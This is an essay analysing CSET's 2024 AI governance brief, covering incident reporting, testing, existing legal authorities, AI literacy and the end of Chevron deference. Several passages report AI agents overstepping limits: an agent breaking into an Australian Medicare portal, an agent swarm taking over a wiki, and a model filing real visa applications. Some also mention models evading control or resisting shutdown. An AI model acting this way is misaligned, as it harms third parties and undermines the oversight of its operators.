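# CSET's "Enabling Principles for AI Governance" (Daniels and Murdick, 2024)

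## What the brief is and the problem it addresses

In July 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University, published *Enabling Principles for AI Governance* (Daniels and Murdick, 2024), a nine-page brief advising US lawmakers and regulators on governing artificial intelligence (AI). In it, Owen J. Daniels and Dewey Murdick ask the government to find out what harms AI systems cause, to teach officials and the public enough about the technology to use and oversee it, and to keep its rules easy to change. They focus on what officials need to know and have practiced before they can write workable rules and fix the ones that fail, and they leave open what those rules should say.

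### CSET and the authors

Georgetown established CSET in January 2019 within its Walsh School of Foreign Service to study the security effects of emerging technologies, according to Georgetown University's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy was its main funder. When Open Philanthropy added $42 million to its grant, CSET reported more than $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025 and a staff of more than 50. Murdick said the money let researchers choose their topics without short-term deliverables. By then they had produced more than 120 reports, and the brief draws on that work.

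In July 2024, Murdick was CSET's executive director and Daniels was its Andrew W. Marshall fellow. Murdick, who trained as a physicist, had held leadership positions at the Department of Homeland Security and at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, according to a biography at DataCite. Daniels had worked on autonomous weapons and the ethics of military AI at the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to his CSET profile, *Owen J. Daniels*. Some of this background is visible in the brief. For example, Daniels and Murdick want a government center to track foreign and domestic AI research from open sources, and they cite a 2020 CSET paper that Murdick co-wrote in support. Murdick left the top post on September 2, 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*.

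Daniels and Murdick say they took the brief's principles from earlier CSET research. The brief reports no new data and has no survey, experiment or case study of its own. Of its 27 endnotes, 14 cite CSET publications, including a then-forthcoming study of aviation regulation. The brief is therefore more a guide to that research than evidence itself, and a reader who doubts a recommendation has to look for support in the earlier reports.

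### Who should regulate

By the summer of 2024, Congress had been debating AI for more than a year without passing a general AI law. Much of the disagreement was over who should regulate AI.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a new AI regulator in a framework that Blumenthal's office released in September 2023. Companies would have to register with this independent body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents, and the body could audit applicants. People harmed by an AI system could sue, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what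 their users post, does not cover AI. To guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, the senators asked for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. The framework was an outline for a bill, and a year later it had not become law, according to the entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals.

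CSET had been open to having a new agency license AI. In June 2023 Murdick told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency to check how people use AI and "to license AI software". CSET repeated the remark in its comments on the senators' framework, adding that licensing would first require definitions of the safety and harms at issue. The brief, a year later, mentions licensing only in an endnote describing the senators' plan. Daniels and Murdick do not reject the Senate proposals, which they call "useful starting points", but they now stress a drawback of new agencies: someone has to settle where their powers end and those of older agencies begin.

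Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, put off the question of who should regulate. Senate Democrats' one-page *SAFE Innovation Framework*, from June 2023, lists five objectives: security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values), explanation and innovation. It has no thresholds, penalties or regulator. Under "explain", the objective is still to determine what information the government needs from developers. Schumer did propose a detailed procedure. In his launch speech (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*), he called innovation the "north star" and argued that ordinary hearings were too slow for a technology that would have changed by the time Congress acted. He proposed bringing developers, scientists, workers and skeptics together in a series of "AI Insight Forums", while the Senate's committees remained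 responsible for the bills. In May 2024 his working group published a 31-page roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also left the drafting to the committees and proposed no specific legislation, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

Agencies could also begin with the powers they already had. CSET had recommended this to Congress after an earlier Senate hearing, favoring "small, incremental, iterative steps" over waiting for one large legislative package. The election calendar was another reason not to wait. In *AI won't pause for the election, and AI regulation shouldn't either*, a FedScoop opinion piece from later in 2024, Daniels and his CSET colleague Jack Corrigan rated the chance of major new legislation before the November election as "slim to none". R Street Institute's *The Schumer AI Framework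 and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* also favors using existing authority before creating new bureaucracy, but partly on the ground that some agencies may already regulate certain automated systems too aggressively. Supporters of using existing law therefore did not necessarily agree on how strictly to apply it.

The Supreme Court added a legal difficulty in June 2024 when it ended Chevron deference, the rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The brief does not mention the ruling, but Murdick and Daniels (2024) discuss it in a companion article published in Fortune on July 11, *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts*.

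### Executive Order 14110

While Congress deliberated, President Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, on October 30, 2023. "Enabling Principles for AI Governance" counts the order, which was in force in July 2024, among the starting points for a comprehensive American approach. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it the same way. This one set out eight guiding principles, covering matters from safety and competition to workers' interests, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. It also gave agencies tasks with deadlines. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

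Its most direct demand on AI companies was a reporting requirement based on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The requirement applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large, broadly applicable models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. Developers had to tell the government about their training runs and the security around them, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests.

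The order based its reporting duty on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a company can estimate before there is a model to test. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, each an elementary calculation on numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

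The order required the Secretary to update these conditions regularly, which is the kind of built-in revision that Daniels and Murdick recommend. They write that revision would matter because future progress may come from better algorithms or better data processing that needs less computing power. If so, a count of operations would miss capable models trained with little computing power.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked President Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after he signed it and about six months after the brief came out. The AI order was one of 78 orders and memoranda on the list, and no reason specific to AI appears in the text. Revocation did not automatically undo what agencies had already done. President Trump told two senior advisers to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Federal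 policy has since addressed the most capable models again. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) provides for developers to give the government access to some of them for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, but does not authorize mandatory licensing.

### The three principles

The first principle in "Enabling Principles for AI Governance" is to "know the terrain of AI risk and harm". Officials would collect reports of AI incidents, invest in methods for measuring what AI systems can do, and continuously monitor research, industry and foreign governments for new capabilities. The second principle, "prepare humans to capitalize on AI", means building AI literacy among policymakers and the public, so that they understand the strengths and failures of AI systems well enough to use or oversee them sensibly. The third and final principle, "preserve adaptability and agility", calls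 for policies that officials can update as AI changes. Here the brief warns against onerous rules, rules that technical progress will soon make obsolete, and legislation that lets established AI companies crowd out competitors through regulatory capture.

Daniels and Murdick call the principles "interlinked and self-reinforcing". They spell out how knowledge supports flexibility, since lawmakers who keep up with AI can respond to new developments and revise their estimates of risk. They say less about how literacy fits in, though their discussion of capture partly explains it. To avoid depending on companies for expertise, a government needs a large, skilled workforce to assess risks and test models, which Daniels and Murdick concede would be hard and expensive to build. Without that workforce, incident reports would go unread or companies would end up interpreting them. Similarly, according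 to the FedScoop article, regulators who understand AI can better recognize where action is most urgent.

The principles can also conflict. Mandatory reporting gives the government better information but burdens companies, and Daniels and Murdick want to keep that burden light. Close contact with industry teaches officials about new systems but gives the largest companies a chance to shape the rules, a problem known as regulatory capture. Daniels and Murdick's answer to capture depends on how far lawmakers want to reduce a risk. Lawmakers who want to eliminate the risk may have to pay for a government-led approach that resists capture, while those content to reduce it may worry less about capture. The brief has no cost estimates to help legislators choose.

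### The muscle-memory argument

The case for starting now, before anyone understands the most advanced systems, takes up only a few sentences of the introduction. It is nonetheless the center of the brief, and it fills the opening paragraph of the one-page summary, CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Enabling Principles for AI Governance"*. As premises and a conclusion it runs like this:

1. AI systems differ so much in how they develop, and in the risks and harms they bring, that a single set of rules for all of them is "implausible, if not impossible".
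2. Regulators who deal with today's harms, and who revise their early rules as they get feedback, build up "muscle memory".
3. That muscle memory is crucial to governing more advanced systems, whose risks nobody yet understands well.
4. Regulators should therefore begin with today's problems, under flexible rules, even though they will have to redo some of the early work.

The first premise is the best supported, since a hiring tool and an autopilot fail in different ways, but it does not settle who should regulate. A single agency could apply different rules to different systems, and the Blumenthal–Hawley license would have covered only general-purpose models and high-risk uses. In an August 2024 essay that CSET summarized, Corrigan and Daniels argue that each sector should have its own rules because AI is a general-purpose technology. That fact can also support having a single regulator,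 because when one model serves banks, hospitals and schools, several agencies may examine the same product, each with a partial view of it.

More depends on the step from the second premise to the third, which assumes that what regulators learn from today's systems will still be useful with very different ones. Daniels and Murdick do not argue for this at length, and they cite no source for it. Their fullest example is creating an incident reporting body. Officials would have to decide where in government to put it, which events count, how to pay for it and who makes the decisions, and Daniels and Murdick expect this experience to help with harder questions. CSET's earlier recommendations to Congress offer a supporting reason, which is that the first steps against current and future risks can be very similar.

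This is believable for administrative skill. An agency that has once set up a reporting channel, hired testers and amended a rule in response to their findings should do it faster the next time. It is less obvious for technical judgment, since years of work on discriminatory hiring software would teach a regulator little about whether a model can deceive the people who supervise it. The first premise, that AI systems differ too much to share a set of rules, adds to the doubt, because experience with some systems may then not prepare anyone for the rest. Daniels and Murdick could best reply that the procedures for making and correcting rules are general, even though the rules are specific to a system.

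Even general procedures have to last long enough to be used again. A government agency's practical experience depends on its staff, files and legal mandate, and it can lose all of these. The revocation of Executive Order 14110, for example, took away a mandate. The argument also depends on having time for several rounds of trial and correction before the advanced systems arrive, and Daniels and Murdick do not estimate how much. They also give no example of a regulator whose work on one technology prepared it for another.

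## Gathering evidence about AI harms

In their first principle, Daniels and Murdick call for incident reports, tests of AI systems and monitoring of new developments. They describe incident reporting in the most detail, so it is the easiest of the three to turn into a procedure.

### Sorting harms

Before collecting evidence, an official has to decide how certain a harm must be to count. Daniels and Murdick suggest sorting harms into four groups: demonstrated, probable, implied and speculative. They describe the groups only briefly, but the full definitions are in an August 2023 CSET overview by Daniels and Heather Frase.

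A demonstrated harm has already happened. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona because its model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognized the victim too late. A probable harm comes from a known weakness in a system already in use, with identifiable people or organizations exposed to it. The overview's example is a 2018 video in which the director Jordan Peele used AI to fake a speech by Barack Obama to warn about such fakes. Political disinformation of this kind later appeared in Ukraine and Turkey, making it a demonstrated harm.

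There is only indirect evidence for an implied harm. In 2020, researchers trained a diagnostic model on widely used X-ray datasets and found that it under-diagnosed some groups of patients. Hospital systems may well have the same fault, since developers commonly train them on such data, but the researchers did not test those systems. A speculative harm, such as an American AI system launching nuclear weapons by accident, depends on systems or conditions that do not exist.

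The groups are ordered by how certain the harms are, regardless of severity. An official who worked through the groups in order would reach the speculative harm last, though it is the worst in the overview. Each group also requires different evidence. Incident reports document demonstrated harms and reveal some probable ones, while testing is usually how implied harms are found. Officials can only watch for signs that speculative harms are becoming possible.

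### Who reports, and to whom

Daniels and Murdick want incident data collected through mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. They rely on a September 2023 explainer in *AI Incident Collection*, where Frase and Dixon compare the three channels.

| Channel | Who reports | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Organizations that a law or regulation covers | Consistent data with fewer gaps, often including causes | Needs legislation and enforcement; burdens small organizations |
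| Voluntary | Companies and individuals who choose to | Lighter burden; more flexible | Under-reporting; companies may leave out damaging details |
| Citizen | The public, journalists and watchdog groups | Quick to set up; good at catching unexpected harms | Messy data that seldom explains causes and follows the news |

Daniels and Murdick would send mandatory and voluntary reports to federal agencies with a clear regulatory role and some distance from AI developers, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FAA is an awkward example, because in an endnote on regulatory capture they cite its growing reliance on manufacturers to certify their own aircraft. Citizen reports could go to a government complaints system or to an outside body such as the UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organization that sponsors the AI Incident Database.

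The public system would leave out military and intelligence incidents. Daniels and Murdick suggest a separate, secure channel for sensitive cases, but they do not say who would run it or how its findings would reach civilian regulators. This gap could matter when the military and hospitals use the same commercial model.

The system could focus at first on incidents that cause tangible harm and "shift political will", including deaths, major property damage and threats to child safety. These cases are relatively easy to recognize, and focusing on them would keep the early workload small but leave out most discrimination. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published four months before the brief, Dixon and Frase (2024) criticized a federal advisory committee for a similar focus on concrete, severe events, arguing that intangible harms, such as biased decisions, are common and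 just as damaging.

Daniels and Murdick expect four benefits from incident reporting. The public and legislators would learn which harms are real, and this knowledge would help in writing laws and settling questions of liability. Regulators could see patterns across industries and respond to the most common harms, for example by requiring developers to retest a system after an update, much as the Food and Drug Administration keeps evaluating pacemakers. Setting up the system would give officials the kind of practice described in the muscle-memory argument. A good American system could also become a model for other countries and a basis for exchanging data with them. The first two benefits depend on good data, but officials would get the practice even if the data were poor.

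### Designing the system

The brief leaves most of the design of incident reporting to other CSET papers. Dixon and Frase (2024) propose that one federal authority set minimum requirements, which each agency could adapt to its own field. Their main warning comes from healthcare, where more than half the states require hospitals to report serious errors, but many have altered the standard list of reportable events, so the data are hard to combine into a national picture.

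Voluntary reporting did worse. A federal patient-safety network that relied on it had 103 registered providers, in a country with 6,129 hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, more than 60 times the 176 reports that a national voluntary system received from the state over a similar period. The two systems may not have counted the same things, however, because the voluntary one asked for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

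Dixon and Frase also point to car crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and it recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. The order probably explains much of the increase, but the comparison is between investigations and reports, and more of these cars were on the road in the later period.

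A report often isn't enough to explain why a system failed. Dixon and Frase therefore want an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. They also suggest that AI systems carry something like a flight recorder to save technical data about the model and its surroundings at the time of an incident. Companies may resist this to protect trade secrets.

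A later paper, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), sets out what an incident report should contain. The reporter would state whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, what type of harm it was and what contributed to it. The severity section covers how many people were exposed, for how long, and whether the damage can be repaired. The reporter would also provide technical documents, describe the setting, the people and organizations involved and the response, and assess the ethical impact. Members of the public would fill in a shorter form.

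Dixon and Frase would make reporting mandatory for near misses as well as incidents. If a self-driving car runs a stop sign at an empty intersection, for example, investigators can learn almost as much from that near miss as from a crash. They prefer voluntary reporting for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event.

The form also needs space for harms that its designers did not anticipate. Frase and Dixon give an example from banking, where a 1970 law led to a highly structured report for transactions above $10,000. Criminals learned to move money without triggering it. The government later added a suspicious activity report with space for free text, which is harder to analyze but much better at revealing new schemes.

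### How reporting fails

A reporting system can fail at its first step, deciding whether an event counts as an incident. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025. The two main public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, classify harms differently, so researchers cannot easily compare or merge their records.

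Companies also have a reason to keep quiet. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help prevent the next incident, but they could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In aviation, a confidential voluntary system offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report their own mistakes. In their Fortune article, Murdick and Daniels proposed an amnesty for AI companies.

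Without a duty or protection of this kind, some incidents become public only when journalists find them. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had taken over a German wiki site (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story. Citizen reporting exposed an incident that OpenAI had not reported voluntarily, but it depended on employees who were willing to talk.

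Even an honest count of incidents can mislead if it ignores how much AI is used. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, 279 of them since the start of that year. Hoffmann links the growth to wider use of AI but also takes it as a sign that prevention may be falling short. The count alone is not enough to support that second conclusion. If incidents rise by half while use doubles, the risk per use falls by a quarter.

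Public-health researchers handle this problem by dividing the number of cases by the number of people exposed. To do the same for AI, a regulator would need to know how often people use a system without trouble, which Dixon and Frase's list does not include. Hoffmann warns that a database built from news stories contains too many attention-grabbing incidents, so the regulator would also need a more representative source.

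### A worked example: the Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed, drawn from documents tabled in parliament.

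OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

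This is hard to place in one of the four groups. The break-in happened, so it is a demonstrated harm if unauthorized access alone counts as harm. But the government said the agent had reached no personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Under Dixon and Frase's definitions, an official might record it as a near miss, because similar behavior on a system with patient records could have done serious damage. The agent's ability to break into such systems also points to a probable harm.

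The brief's first priorities would exclude the case because nobody died, there was no major property damage and no child was at risk. Citizen reporting would not have helped either, because Australia's own security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. The secure channel is for military and intelligence cases, but this case involved a civilian website. The remaining option is voluntary reporting, which is how Australia found out, but the report came late and went to the wrong inbox.

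A mandatory rule covering near misses would have worked better, but how much better depends on when the reporting period begins. If companies had seven days from discovery to report, OpenAI would have had to report by August 19, three weeks before it did. That deadline would not have shortened the roughly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that delay, a regulator would have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep usable logs.

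The breach also crossed a border. Under an American system, OpenAI would presumably have told an American agency, but Daniels and Murdick do not explain how that agency would warn a foreign victim. They mention cooperation with other countries only as a possible later benefit.

### Which duties are in force

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal law that requires companies to report AI incidents. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, officials were still designing the process at the time. Guidance that three federal agencies published that month is voluntary.

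The guidance does adopt a definition that suits the Medicare case. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets past its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A company therefore does not have to determine whether harm occurred before it reports.

Congress has considered making reports compulsory. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days after discovering an incident to notify the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). The bill would cover attempts by a model to evade control, gain unauthorized access or resist being shut down. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a separate measure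 with reporting requirements was among 11 AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, but that none had reached the House floor.

Some states have passed their own reporting laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As enacted, the law defines critical incidents mainly through death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not qualify. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but takes effect only in January 2027.

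Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act also includes a reporting requirement for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's main rules for those systems. Three sets of Chinese AI rules require providers to report violations to the authorities and accept complaints from the public. Dixon and Frase note that these rules focus on illegal activity and may miss technical failures.

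Australia is still preparing its law. The government plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### Testing and evaluation

Unlike incident reports, testing can find a weakness before something goes wrong, but Daniels and Murdick say the science of measuring AI systems is still in early development. They ask the government to pay for basic research and for standard methods that developers and regulators can share. The methods should measure what a system can do and whether it is robust, fair and secure.

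In 2024 the main federal body for this work was the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Daniels and Murdick called it promising but doubted that it had the resources for the tasks assigned to it by Executive Order 14110 and other policies. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

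A draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would make CAISI much more powerful. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026. The other two rely on independent organizations for testing.

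Incident data can help make up for the limits of tests. Systems may fail in conditions that testers did not try, and Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities. Many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems or people who supervised a system badly, and testing the model alone may miss those causes.

Testing can also cause incidents. Anthropic asked a model to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. According to Hoefer, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

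### Horizon scanning

Daniels and Murdick call the continuous monitoring in their first principle "horizon scanning." They want it mainly to prevent technological surprise, which happens when a country discovers too late that a competitor has developed an advanced capability. They are especially concerned about China and other authoritarian states that might use AI for mass surveillance or political disinformation.

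Daniels and Murdick's main proposal is a government monitoring center that would work from published and publicly available information. Intelligence agencies would combine its findings with classified material and probably focus on technology that strengthens military systems. Civilian agencies could look for applications likely to affect the economy or society. They do not say where the center would sit, what it would cost or how its staff would pick out the few important developments from a very large volume of research.

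Such a center could follow published research and products on the market, but it would learn little about what companies keep private. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, for example, was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. To learn about systems like it, a government needs access to the company or a report from it.

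## Applying existing law and training the people who use it

An agency can act on evidence of harm only if it has the legal power to do so. Daniels and Murdick's third principle is that policymakers should look first at existing authorities, the legal powers agencies already hold, which may cover AI without a new statute. Officials are familiar with these powers and can use them sooner than new ones. But an inspector who does not understand machine learning will struggle to apply an old safety rule to it, so this approach also requires the training that the second principle calls for.

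The brief suggests that some discrimination and copyright infringement may already fall under older laws, for instance the Civil Rights Act of 1964 or the Federal Trade Commission Act. Discrimination is the stronger example because copyright has its own statute. Daniels and Murdick expect some agencies to hesitate even where the law is clear, because they lack money, have no precedent for the technology or face procedural hurdles.

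### Mapping existing authorities

In the same month as the brief, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, set out a method for finding these powers. It has roughly five steps:

1. Choose a sector and narrow it to one part, such as commercial aviation within transportation.
2. List the ways that part of the sector uses AI, or soon may, and what could go wrong.
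3. Find the agency responsible, and then the office within it.
4. Read the statutes to see what powers that office has.
5. Compare its current rules and procedures with the way AI systems behave, and record the gaps.

An agency official can instead start with an office's powers and ask which AI uses they cover. President Trump asked regulators for this kind of review in 2019, but few responded. The Department of Health and Human Services did, and it found that laws on civil rights, education and safe industry practices could apply to AI even if they do not mention it.

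The remedy depends on the kind of gap. Only Congress can give an agency a legal power it lacks, but the agency can often update its own procedures, and fixing a shortage of staff or testing tools mostly requires money.

Finance and healthcare would be good places to map next. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 enacted and proposed federal AI documents with the views of 272 experts. The experts rated both sectors as highly vulnerable to AI risks, yet the documents covered them less than public administration or national security. The study left out most general laws, such as those on lending or patient safety, so this does not prove that either sector lacks protection. An authority map would show whether those laws cover the risks.

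### The aviation study

Corrigan and colleagues tried their method on the FAA, looking at AI aboard aircraft and in air traffic control.

| Step | Aboard aircraft | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Helping to run the flight management system, which handles navigation and performance | Suggesting flight paths and forecasting traffic |
| Legal power | Certifying aircraft; licensing pilots and approving their training | Developing, testing and choosing control systems; training controllers |
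| Main gaps | Software checks and pilot training do not account for AI | The FAA both runs and regulates the system; current rules do not clearly address opaque AI |

No commercial plane can legally fly without FAA certification, which covers every technology on board. The agency can also use pilot licensing to require pilots to show that they can handle a plane equipped with AI. Corrigan and colleagues concluded that the FAA probably needed no new legal authority for onboard AI.

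The FAA's procedures were less ready for machine learning. Its software checks call for "repeatable and deterministic results", meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Engineers must also trace the software's behavior back to written requirements and test typical inputs thoroughly. This works for conventional flight software because engineers write its rules. A machine-learning model gets its behavior from training data, and the FAA's checks did not cover the quality of that data. The model may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to the pilot. Engineers could make its results more repeatable by preventing it from learning after certification, but they still could not trace each response to a requirement.

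The answer also depends on the AI use chosen at the second step. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization that favors light regulation, points out that FAA rules require pilots to hold a certificate and pass a medical examination. Those rules make sense for a person working alongside AI but not for a plane that flies itself, so a map that shows full coverage today could have a large gap once planes fly without pilots.

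Corrigan and colleagues expect many other regulators to find that they, too, have enough power. However, aviation is a favorable test because the FAA approves products before anyone uses them and has decades of experience with automation. An agency that mostly acts after harm occurs would be in a weaker position. The researchers were also not specialists, and they warned that they had probably missed some relevant powers.

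### AI literacy

Daniels and Murdick want policymakers to know the main types of AI model, what each does well and badly, and how poor data or bias can distort the results. They also want policymakers to expect strange failures that nobody can fully explain, and to recognize when a machine's advice is swaying human judgment. They want the public to be taught about AI from as early as possible and through adulthood. Workers would learn when to rely on an AI system and when to doubt it, and citizens would learn to watch for convincing fakes.

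Corrigan and colleagues think it is easier for agencies to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry. The training would have to address automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation by default. Air traffic controllers are already prone to it because they work under heavy time pressure.

The brief gives little evidence that such training works. Daniels and Murdick recommend learning from Finland and cite a 2020 Reuters report on the country's aim of teaching 1% of all Europeans the basics of AI. That target measures how many people learn the basics, not whether they use AI more sensibly afterward.

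Two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in 2018 and 2019, offer some indirect evidence for training people before they have to rely on a new system. Boeing had changed the plane's flight software in a way that made it harder for pilots to override, and the change played a direct role in both crashes. Investigators found that Boeing had not given pilots adequate notice, training or guidance. The evidence is indirect because the software was conventional automation rather than AI. The case also shows the limits of training, since part of the problem was the design.

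People can study AI without learning about its risks in detail. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from 18 state AI committees and found that the reports emphasized benefits over risks and discussed the risks briefly and vaguely. Some of this may reflect political priorities rather than ignorance.

An agency could test its own course cheaply by giving trained and untrained staff the same set of AI recommendations, some of them wrong, and counting how many errors each group catches. If the course works, the trained group should reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

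### Who does the testing

Daniels and Murdick also present skilled staff as the main protection against regulatory capture, though an expensive one. They warn that if a government saves money by leaving testing to the companies, major AI firms could develop standards that suit their own way of building models and put competitors at a disadvantage.

When the FAA lacked staff, it handed some certification work to third parties, as the law allows. Watchdog groups warned for years that it supervised them poorly, and Corrigan and colleagues report that these lapses have been implicated in recent safety incidents involving Boeing aircraft. In 2024 the agency did not appear to have the experts needed to update its procedures for AI, so it would be tempted to outsource again.

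The FAA's experience suggests that outsourcing testing saves less than it appears to, because the agency still needs its own experts to judge the outside testers' work. That experience also weakens the brief's suggestion that lawmakers may worry less about regulatory capture if they aim only to reduce a risk, since a regulator that cannot check a company's tests does not know how much the risk has fallen.

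Keeping the work inside government does not fully solve the problem either. The FAA helps develop air traffic control equipment, certifies it as safe and then operates it, which some experts see as a conflict of interest.

### How Loper Bright weakens the plan

Since the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. They can still consider an agency's expertise under an older doctrine, Skidmore deference, but the agency has to convince them that its reading is correct.

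This matters most when an agency stretches an old law to cover AI. The FAA is fairly safe from challenge. Its statute requires it to set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and other equipment, whether or not they contain AI, as Corrigan and Daniels note in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. An agency that relies on a vaguer phrase would be easier to challenge.

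The end of *Chevron* deference may weaken some rules before anyone challenges them in court. In FedScoop's *Chevron’s downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws*, from July 2024, the administrative law scholar Cary Coglianese predicted that agency lawyers would advise more caution, and that officials might propose less ambitious rules as a result. Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum added that federal courts could interpret the same law differently. A company operating nationwide might then face conflicting interpretations of a single national rule.

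In their Fortune article on the ruling, Murdick and Daniels say agencies should use existing powers "rather than pursuing new regulations", but in the brief they expect AI to need some new types of regulation. These positions are compatible if agencies use the powers they have while Congress fills the gaps. However, in the article they also call it "nearly impossible" for a partisan Congress to write unambiguous laws about complex technologies. They still want the government to mandate comprehensive incident reporting, which would probably require a new law.

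The article also changes the principles. AI literacy, previously a separate principle, is now part of the one on flexibility, and judges now need it as well as policymakers. The new third principle is to build on America's culture of innovation and its decentralized economy, mainly to stay ahead of China. Murdick and Daniels propose incentives for breakthrough research, tax breaks for bringing supply chains to the United States and friendly countries, and support for startups. These measures might produce better AI but would not help an agency supervise it.

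### The dispute over old frameworks

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, thought the ruling showed why AI safety should not be left to dozens of separate agencies. In *Supreme Court’s Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024), the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that existing regulators lacked the authority to regulate AI safety. He wanted Congress to give a technically skilled AI safety regulator explicit power to adjust policy as the technology changed. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, similarly told FedScoop that if Congress wants an agency to interpret and update AI rules, it has to name one, since no single agency has that job.

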